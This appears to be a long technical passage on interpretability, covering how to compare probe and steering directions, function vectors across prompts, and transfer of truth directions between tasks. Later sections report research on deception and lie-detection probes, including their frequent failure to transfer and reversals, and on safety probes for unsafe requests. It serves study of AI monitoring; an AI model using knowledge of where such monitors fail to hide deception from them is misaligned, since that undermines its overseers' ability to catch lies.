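A low cosine between two probes' weights can be misleading even with unlimited data, because it counts dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. The Mahalanobis cosine weights the dot product with Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations:

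cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Probe A gives an activation x the score w_A·x plus a constant. Over a dataset whose activations have covariance Σ, the variance of that score is w_AᵀΣw_A, and its covariance with probe B's score is w_AᵀΣw_B. The Mahalanobis cosine divides this covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores, so it equals their correlation. A researcher can compute it by running both probes on the same examples and correlating the scores.

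Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6. It is positive because most of the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first entry, which they weight equally.

The noise-cancelling probes in the earlier example behave similarly. Their ordinary cosine is −0.6, but their scores on the second task's data have a correlation of 0.73, which is why the first probe still worked well there.

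A short argument links this correlation to transfer. Suppose probe B is a least-squares regression fitted to the labels y of a new task. The part of y that B fails to predict is uncorrelated with every entry of the activations, because otherwise the regression would have used that entry to improve its fit. Probe A's score is a weighted sum of those entries, so it can be correlated with the labels only through B's score. It follows that

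corr(A, y) = corr(A, B) × corr(B, y).

Probe A's performance on the new task is B's performance multiplied by the Mahalanobis cosine. In the example, that is 0.73 × 0.92 = 0.67. For logistic probes the relation is only approximate.

Real probes follow this pattern closely. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each of their truth datasets, tested it on the others, and plotted AUROC against the similarity of the two datasets' probes. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC with the Mahalanobis cosine and 56% with the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets. It did not distinguish a probe for truths of definition tested on empirical facts (AUROC 0.99) from a sycophancy probe tested on definitions (0.60).

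They also simulated five kinds of data, with distributions ranging from normal to heavy-tailed and skewed. The data had 500 to 1,000 dimensions, most of which carried little variance. R² was 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

Despite the R² of 0.98, the Mahalanobis cosine has limited use for predicting how well a probe will transfer. Computing it requires a probe trained on the new task, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The close relationship is also unsurprising given the equation above. The result is more useful for explaining why probes with almost perpendicular weights can transfer, which is that their scores are correlated. This correlation depends on the dataset used to compute Σ, so two probes can agree on one set of prompts and disagree on another.

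Noise lowers this correlation, as it does an ordinary cosine. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a correction for this noise when comparing two observers' decision scores, again using split halves.

Adding a constant to every score changes neither a correlation nor AUROC. In a simulation by Varshney, such a shift left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the original cut-off from 73.5% to 55%.

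### Steering directions and the causal inner product

Covariance weighting suits probes, but steering directions are displacements. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and displacements respond in opposite ways to a change of units. Suppose a researcher records the first entry of every activation in units half as large, which doubles its value. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), and a probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.5, 1) to produce the same scores. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine drops from 1 to 0.8. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on how the researcher scaled the entries.

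Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found a similar ambiguity in the model's last step. Let γ be a token's unembedding row and λ the final activation, so that the token's logit is γ·λ. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ without changing any logits, but the angles between the rows can change a great deal. Training depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't determine which set of angles is correct.

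Park and colleagues therefore chose a geometry based on meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" illustrate. A switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian are not. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are perpendicular. Finding one requires a further assumption: if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to a family of possible inner products, from which they used the simplest:

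⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where u and v are differences between unembedding rows, such as "queen" minus "king", and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the rows over the vocabulary.

The Mahalanobis cosine uses a covariance matrix, but this formula uses the inverse of one because u and v are displacements between rows. Multiplying a displacement by Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns it into a readout of the rows, and applying the Mahalanobis formula to two such readouts gives uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v again. Park and colleagues steer the model by adding the same product, Cov(γ)⁻¹u, to the final activation.

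They tested the idea on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For all but one, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, apart from related groups such as verb forms and languages. For the prompt "Long live the", steering from male to female made "queen" the most likely next word. On a set of similar prompts, it raised "queen" relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king".

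The near-perpendicular pairs are the weakest part of this evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that multiplying by an inverse covariance makes almost everything look perpendicular. The multiplication equalises the variance in all directions, and vectors spread evenly over many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. After the same transformation, words for joy had roughly zero overlap with the direction for sadness, although one would expect a negative value. Categories made of random objects, such as toasters and penguins, gave the same pattern, and so did a random unembedding matrix. A value near zero under the causal inner product is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent. Values far from zero and the steering results are more informative.

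The method also covers only concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness, as Nguyen and Leng (2025) note in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They instead compute directions from activation differences and use the vocabulary's covariance only to set the length of each difference before summing them. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) stays closer to the original method and compares concept directions in different languages through the embeddings and unembeddings.

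Two steering vectors in a middle layer are best compared by their effects on the output. The Jacobian from that layer to the output differs between prompts, so the cosine between those effects also differs.

### Subspaces and large sets of directions

A property may occupy several directions in each task. Comparing one direction per task can then miss an overlap, as with the perpendicular truth probes that classify each other's examples perfectly. Principal angles compare whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains when the vectors must be perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace. To compute the angles, researchers form matrices Q_A and Q_B, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the respective subspaces. The singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines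 of the principal angles.

For example, suppose one task uses the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another uses the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines of the principal angles between the planes are 1 and 0.6, because the planes share one direction exactly and another partly. A researcher who extracted only (0, 1, 0) from the first task and (1, 0, 0) from the second would find a cosine of 0.

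Principal angles show more alignment by chance than a comparison of two single directions, because they are computed from the best-matching directions in each subspace. Between two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine is typically about 0.09, compared with 0.016 for two random vectors. Adding poorly estimated directions to a subspace raises this chance level and contributes nothing useful.

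To compare many tasks at once, a researcher can scale each task's direction to length one and stack the directions as the rows of a matrix. The squares of the matrix's singular values add up to m, the number of tasks. If all the directions are the same, the first squared singular value is m and the rest are zero. If they are all perpendicular, every squared singular value is 1. If every pair has cosine c, the first is 1 + (m − 1)c and the others are 1 − c. Ten directions with pairwise cosines of 0.3 therefore give one squared singular value of 3.7 and nine of 0.7, whereas ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions give values between about 0.9 and 1.1. The large first value shows that the ten directions share a component, even though each pair is 73° apart.

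Reversing any of the directions, even half of them, does not change the singular values. Before treating the first component as common to all the tasks, the researcher should check that its dot products with the directions are all positive or all negative.

| Comparison | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two differences in means at the same layer | Ordinary cosine | Depends on the scale of the entries |
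| Two probes applied to the same data | Mahalanobis cosine | Can change with the dataset |
| Two word-level concepts at the last layer | Causal inner product | Makes unrelated and opposite concepts look perpendicular |
| Two tasks with several directions each | Principal angles | High chance level for large subspaces |
| Directions from many tasks | Singular values of the stack | Ignores sign |

### High cosines with trivial causes

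An activation usually consists of a large vector common to all prompts and a smaller part specific to the prompt. For example, if the common vector has length 10 and two activations have specific parts of length 3, perpendicular to the common vector and to each other, the cosine between the activations is 100/109, or about 0.92, even though the cosine between their specific parts is 0. A difference in means removes the common vector, but a researcher who represents each task by its mean activation has to subtract it separately.

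The cosine also depends on what is subtracted. With only two tasks, subtracting their average leaves two exactly opposite vectors and a cosine of −1, whatever the tasks are. With five unrelated tasks of similar size, the average cosine after subtraction is about −0.25. Taking the mean from a separate, broad set of prompts avoids this negative bias.

Subtraction can also leave a trivial shared component, such as the embedding difference that is the same for all questions in Armstrong's forced-answer method. Later layers add to this vector without necessarily removing it. If each question's own contribution is as long as the original difference, and perpendicular to it and to the other questions' contributions, any two questions still have a cosine of 0.5. The right baseline is therefore the cosine between unrelated questions. Testing whether more similar pairs of questions influence each other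 more, as Armstrong did, is less vulnerable to this problem, because a constant present in every pair can't explain differences between pairs.

Reproducibility doesn't protect against this kind of error. Said and colleagues averaged the AfroLlama model's activations over each Yoruba message and found a layer where the split-half cosine was 0.94. But the supposed sentiment direction at that layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. They excluded layers where this absolute cosine was 0.15 or more.

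### Probes that kept working after a rotation

A moderately high cosine can be enough for a probe to transfer almost perfectly. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Each base model has two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on another model's outputs. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to both successors and measured the angle between the base model's difference in means and each successor's.

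| Base model | AUROC on base model | AUROC on reasoning model | Rotation | AUROC on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

*Probes trained on each base model and applied unchanged to its successors, as measured by Tsatsos on held-out types of prompt.*

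AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the directions had rotated by 17° to 35°. On prompts from a separate benchmark not used to train the probes, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

These results are easier to reconcile given that two directions 35° apart still have a cosine of 0.82. If safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds of equal size, projecting them onto a probe direction at an angle θ to the line between their centres multiplies the gap between the centres by cos θ and leaves the spread of each cloud unchanged. A probe trained on the Llama reasoning model itself had an AUROC of 0.930. Shrinking the gap to 82% would reduce that to about 0.887, and the transferred probe reached 0.897. The successors' activations were also slightly easier to separate than the base models', which offset some of the loss.

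For the reasoning models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% that the angles predict. One possible reason is that part of the rotation was in directions the probe doesn't use. But the margins of error are wide, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Training the reasoning models had rotated these by similar amounts, so it had changed something more general than the representation of safety. The measured angles depended on rescaling each entry by its standard deviation in the base model. Without that step, the cosine for the smallest Qwen model and its reasoning successor varied from 0.63 to 0.99 between subsets of the data, because a few entries with very large values dominated it.

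Changing the dataset reduced the probes' performance far more than changing the model did. On the separate benchmark, the base models' probes had AUROCs of 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the text. A cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the original dataset caught 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the new one.

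## Comparing prompts for the same task

Someone who wants a language model to give the opposite of "push" can write "The antonym of push is", or list a few pairs such as "narrow: wide" and end with "push:". The task is the same, but the model may do much better with one prompt than the other. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonym questions could differ by a factor of four between prompts.

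If a model represents a task the same way regardless of the prompt, a vector extracted from one prompt should make the model perform the task when given another. Most tests of this idea use function vectors.

### How to extract a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on prompts that each listed some antonym pairs and ended with a new word. They averaged the activations at the last token after layer 12. When they added this average at the same place in a prompt with no examples, the model gave the correct opposite 24.3% of the time.

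That average also contains whatever else the prompts have in common, such as their format. To get a more effective vector, Todd and colleagues used only the outputs of certain attention heads, because heads carry information from the examples to the last token. The procedure for antonyms is as follows.

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average over the prompts to get a mean output for each head.
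2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "narrow" might come with "grant" instead of "wide". The examples no longer demonstrate a task, and the model usually gives the correct answer a lower probability.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its mean from step 1. The head's effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer y:

   effect = P(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt).

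The method repeats this for every head and averages each head's effect over many prompts and tasks. It then takes the heads with the largest average effects and adds up their mean outputs on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

Steps 2 and 3 are a kind of patching called causal mediation analysis. Todd and colleagues used the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. Because they averaged the effects over tasks, the same ten heads supply the function vector for every task, and only their mean outputs differ between tasks.

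They then added each vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the plain average activation raised it only to 9.5%. These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. For antonyms alone, accuracy with the vector was 48.2%.

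The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens for 1.5% of words without the vector and 55.2% with it. With the vector, it also produced antonyms 52.7% of the time when prompted for a synonym. When Todd and colleagues varied the question-and-answer format in 20 ways, accuracy over the six tasks averaged 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. They describe this as similar to the original 57.5%, though it is almost a third lower.

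A function vector encodes more than likely answers. Applying the unembedding matrix to the antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy" as the top tokens. When Todd and colleagues built another vector to match its top hundred tokens, that vector achieved only 4.8% accuracy. Function vectors also have little effect in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation that the remaining layers have to carry out.

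Hendel and colleagues (2023) described a similar object, the task vector, which is the whole activation at the last token of a prompt with examples, taken from a middle layer. They copied it over the activation at the same place in a prompt without examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that in Gemma 3 models the colon just before the answer gave task vectors that transferred well, while most other formatting tokens did not. Yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from activations throughout the prompt. Two prompts can therefore share activation patterns that identify the task, even at tokens where copying the activation would not make the model perform it.

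Some tasks don't seem to fit into one vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues got better task vectors from prompts with more examples on 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruit in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, the task vectors for these recovered less than half the accuracy the model reached with the examples in its prompt.

### Moving a vector between templates

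Even a fairly small change to a prompt, such as a different template, can make a truth probe fail. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models, with eight templates per task. The antonym templates included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?" Nadaf used the difference in means between prompts with examples and prompts without them, without selecting attention heads. Testing each template's vector on the seven other templates gave 56 ordered pairs per task and model, or 4,032 in total.

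Most vectors transferred well to other templates. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the antonym vectors had an average accuracy of 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on the others. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 79.3% for the past tense, and from 83.3% to 65.6% for translation into Spanish, the largest drop. Vectors transferred no better between templates in the same style, such as two questions, than between templates in different styles. How well a vector worked on its own template was a better predictor of how well it worked on the others, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93.

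These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they are the best over many layers and steering strengths. A more serious concern is that every template names its task. Since "antonym(push) =" already specifies the task, a vector that only encouraged a short, immediate answer could also raise accuracy. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks where the model already did well without it. Todd and colleagues used prompts containing only a query word, which better test whether the vector itself specifies the task.

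Nadaf also tested whether transfer between two templates works better when their vectors have a higher cosine similarity. A regression that used only each task's average transfer accuracy explained 40–59% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the cosine similarity raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. In the model where it helped most, it explained about 2% of the variance that the task had left unexplained (48.8% of the total), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 once the task is known.

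### Why pooling tasks can mislead

Across 12 tasks, the correlation between the vectors' cosine similarity and transfer was between −0.20 and +0.13, depending on the model. An earlier study with three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57, which would mean that more similar vectors transfer worse, but the vectors for two of those tasks hardly worked even on their own templates. Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

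| Task | Cosine between the two templates' vectors | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | 80% |
| Easy | 0.65 | 85% |
| Easy | 0.75 | 90% |
| Hard | 0.75 | 5% |
| Hard | 0.85 | 10% |
| Hard | 0.95 | 15% |

*Invented figures for three pairs of templates on each of two tasks.*

Within each task, a higher cosine always goes with better transfer, but the correlation over all six rows is −0.70 because the hard task has the higher cosines. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the hard task had the lower cosines, pooling could make cosine look like a good predictor even if it had no predictive value within either task. Computing the correlation separately for each task, or first subtracting each task's average from both columns, avoids these problems.

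The same table shows that a small gain in explained variance can be misleading. The task alone explains 98.8% of the variance in the table, so the cosine can add only 1.2 points, even though it predicts accuracy perfectly within each task. Nadaf's result is more informative because the task left at least 41% of the variance unexplained, and the cosine still added almost nothing.

Nadaf counts 4,616 pairs in the base Llama model with a cosine above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 40%. Each model has only 672 ordered pairs of templates, so the analysis apparently includes each pair at several layers. In layers where steering doesn't work, accuracy is low whatever the cosine, so including them could hide a relationship that exists in the layers where steering works. Even so, the finding is a good reason to test transfer directly instead of inferring it from a cosine.

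The paper's title refers to a separate comparison with the logit lens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded although the logit lens rarely found the correct answer at any layer of the unsteered run. For capital cities in the base Llama model, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the correct token was among the logit lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Even after steering, the correct token was in the top ten at most 7.8% of the time, and at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. Most of the correct capitals therefore probably appeared later in the five-token completions that Nadaf scored.

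### How examples add up

Two prompts can have the same template and still demonstrate the task with different examples. The vectors that Todd and colleagues used are averages over many such prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead computed a function vector for each prompt, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They then blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example and the query word, which gave a separate vector for each example. Finally, they fitted the full vector v as a weighted sum of the example vectors:

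v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

The weights depended on an example's position in the prompt but were the same for a whole batch of prompts. The fitted vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and explained at least 87.5% of their variance. Adding the fitted vectors to prompts without examples recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy. Some additivity follows from the architecture, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. But the attention weights could have varied so much from prompt to prompt that no fixed set of weights would fit.

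In ordinary prompts, later examples get more attention. When some examples are ambiguous, attention shifts towards the clear ones. For instance, "put: put" could demonstrate either the past tense or copying, whereas "write: wrote" rules out copying. Wang and colleagues built past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. When they prevented the examples from attending to one another, those three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples, about an equal share. When the examples could attend to one another as normal, the same three received 61%.

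Further patching experiments separated changes in which examples the heads attended to from changes in what the heads copied. Letting the examples interact improved the function vectors mostly by changing which examples the heads attended to. Two prompts for the same task can therefore give different function vectors, because each vector is a different mixture of examples, and a few ambiguous examples need not dominate the mixture.

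### Examples against instructions

An instruction changes the prompt much more than a new template or a new set of examples does. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) adapted the extraction procedure to instructions. A larger model wrote many instructions for each of about 50 tasks, such as "Create an opposing term" for antonyms, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each model and task. An instruction has no examples to shuffle, so in step 2 they replaced it with random tokens, ordinary text or an instruction for another task, similar in length and probability to the original.

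In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither examples nor instructions from below 20% to above 50%. Real instructions still worked much better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 85% of questions correctly when it was given one of its five best instructions. Vectors from examples worked better on prompts with shuffled examples, the setting used to select their heads. Each kind of vector did worse in the other's setting, but the instruction vectors did so by a larger margin.

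The two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 would have less than one in common on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance. The cut-off of 20 may understate the overlap, because the effect of instructions is spread over more heads.

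Davidson and colleagues took the heads that were in both sets and compared their mean outputs under examples with their mean outputs under instructions. The cosine similarity was higher in later layers. Short and long instructions gave more similar outputs than instructions and examples did. These cosines may be inflated because the researchers did not subtract a common vector from the means before comparing them.

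Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the activations.

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from heads chosen with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and outputs recorded on the other. Accuracy usually fell less when the heads were chosen with instructions and the outputs recorded on examples. They conclude that the instruction heads are also somewhat useful for examples, and that the example heads are less useful for instructions. The heads' measured causal effects support this in absolute terms, but the asymmetry reverses when effects are compared with those of the best heads for each kind of prompt. On prompts with examples, the instruction heads had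 16–25% of the average effect of the example heads, while on prompts with instructions, the example heads had 28–50% of the average effect of the instruction heads. The reported asymmetry therefore seems weak evidence that one mechanism is more basic.

They acknowledge that their method could have missed a common representation. Yang and colleagues looked for one with a different method and found much more overlap.

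### Heads whose output describes the task

Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head. On a prompt asking for a capital city, some heads' outputs decoded to words like "cities", which describe the task without answering it. They call such heads lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten decoded tokens is on a list of words for the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. It qualifies for a prompting style if it meets this criterion on at least 10% of prompts in that style.

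Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were shared between instructions and examples. For example, head 22 in layer 13 gave "opposite" and "reverse" both for "The antonym of push is" and for a list of antonym pairs ending in "push:". Similar tasks often used some of the same heads, but with different outputs. One head gave "cities" for capitals and "companies" for the makers of products, so a shared head doesn't by itself imply a shared direction.

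To test whether the heads' outputs had the same effect, Yang and colleagues averaged them over prompts of one kind, scaled them up, and patched them into a prompt with only the query word. Outputs from examples and from several wordings of the instruction improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not. Patching recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only a small part of the mechanism for some tasks.

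Some wordings may fail because they activate the model's lexical task heads too weakly. Prompts that the model answered correctly tended to activate more of these heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy and the strength of these heads rose together as the number of examples in the prompt increased. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it can't distinguish two wordings that produce the same direction, even though one could produce it too weakly to determine the answer.

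Other failures involve a competing task. In one prompt, the examples were "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the query was "Bluesmobile", the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was the manufacturer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The second example was misleading because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Prompts with this example activated the heads for naming a product's country more strongly and the heads for naming its maker less strongly. Wang and colleagues studied a similar ambiguity, but here the model had too little clear evidence to settle on the intended task.

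The 73% figure depends on lenient criteria, since a head needs only one matching word in ten on a tenth of prompts to qualify. The word lists are also subjective, although lists written by other language models identified similar heads. Instructions usually name the task, so some heads may qualify on them just by copying a word from the prompt. The patching results are better evidence of a common representation than the overlap is.

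### Shared heads and different vectors

The two studies can both be right, because they selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues looked for heads with large effects on the answer, averaged over tasks, while Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output described a particular task in words. Yang and colleagues found that these lexical task heads were largely separate from the function-vector heads in the same model. A model can therefore have one set of heads that responds to a task in much the same way under both prompting styles, and another set whose membership depends on the style.

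The complete vectors can then differ a lot and still have similar effects. Suppose, as with the forced-answer directions, that each vector is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, and that all these parts are perpendicular. The two vectors would have a cosine of only 0.5, but adding either one would add the whole shared part. If that part were enough to trigger the task, both vectors would work. If the model also needed the part specific to examples to do the task when the prompt is full of shuffled pairs, the instruction vector would do worse on those prompts, as Davidson and colleagues found.

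## Comparing tasks: directions for truth and correctness

A vector for one task often still works when the prompt changes. Changing the task is a harder test, and researchers have done this most often with directions for truth. They test whether the direction that separates true from false statements about cities also works for sums, ethical judgements or the model's own answers.

### How to read a transfer matrix

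The standard tool is a transfer matrix. A researcher trains a probe on each task, freezes it, and measures its AUROC on every task. In the matrix below, each row is a training task and each column is a test task, though some papers swap the rows and columns. The diagonal uses held-out examples from the training task.

| Trained on | Cities | Negated cities | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
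| Negated cities | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

*Invented AUROC values for three tasks.*

The fair comparison for any entry is the diagonal entry in its column, where the probe is trained and tested on the same task. The cities probe has an AUROC of 0.62 on arithmetic, but the arithmetic probe itself reaches only 0.65, so the cities probe picks up most of the signal that a linear probe can find there. The matrix need not be symmetric, and here the arithmetic probe does well on cities, where the classes are easy to separate.

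An entry near 0 means the probe ranks examples backwards, while an entry near 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The cities probe ranks negated statements almost perfectly backwards, so flipping its sign would raise the AUROC from 0.05 to 0.95. The two tasks share an axis, but with opposite signs. Averaging can hide this kind of reversal. The six off-diagonal entries have a mean of 0.51, close to chance, although two show good transfer and two others show an almost perfect reversal.

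*Cross-dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a LessWrong post, tested probes across five models and three datasets. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.468 on the others. Eleven of the 30 cross-dataset values were below 0.5. Given the mean of 0.468, those 11 must average about 0.41 or less, so some probes were probably pointing the wrong way.

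### Statements the model reads and answers it gives

Researchers use "truth" for several properties, which causes much of the apparent disagreement between their results. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied statements that the model reads, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam," and excluded the question of whether a model answers correctly. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's own answers are correct. They had a model answer questions, used another model to check each answer against a reference, and trained probes to predict the verdict from the activation at the end of the answer.

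A model can represent an answer as true even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so. A probe that perfectly tracked what the model represents as true would give this answer a high score and miss the error. To catch the error, a probe needs some other signal, such as the model's uncertainty or the difficulty of the question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) cites work that predicts a model's accuracy from the question alone, before the model answers. Signs of difficulty could easily differ between trivia and word problems even if the model represents truth in the same way for both.

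Lying is another distinct category. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data, an answer counts as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user, even if the original was wrong.

### Why probes reversed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found an early failure of transfer in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B. After training on other topics, such as animals and companies, the networks classified scientific facts as true or false with 81–83% accuracy. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

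Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements together with their opposites was a partial remedy. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy, despite having been trained only on comparisons of numbers. They suggested that a probe trained on one kind of statement partly detects something other than truth, such as a close association between two words. For example, "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France".

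In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described this with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Ignoring everything else in the activation,

h = τg + τps,

where g is a general truth direction and s is a direction whose sign depends on the statement's polarity. The product τp is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, so s behaves like Marks and Tegmark's association. The difference in means is 2(g + s) for affirmative statements and 2(g − s) for negated ones. If g and s are perpendicular, the cosine between these two directions is

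(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖s‖²).

A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore transfers to negated ones if g is longer than s, but its predictions reverse if s is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels s and leaves g.

The relative sizes of g and s change with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that g explained about 10% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and s about 38%. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of −0.58. Consistent with this, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on their negations in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the shares were about equal, giving a cosine of about 0. By the middle layers, g dominated and the probes transferred.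 Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later ones, and aligned in still later ones.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. That seems right for the Llama models they studied. But the reversal isn't always confined to early layers. Levinstein and Herrmann saw it in LLaMA 30B at all three layers they tested (52, 56 and 60 of 60).

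Separating g from s also helped to detect lies. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on simple statements detected a model's lies in 52 role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. According to a reply to a reader's question in an Alignment Forum summary of the work, g might itself be a combination of more basic features, some of which could change sign in untested situations.

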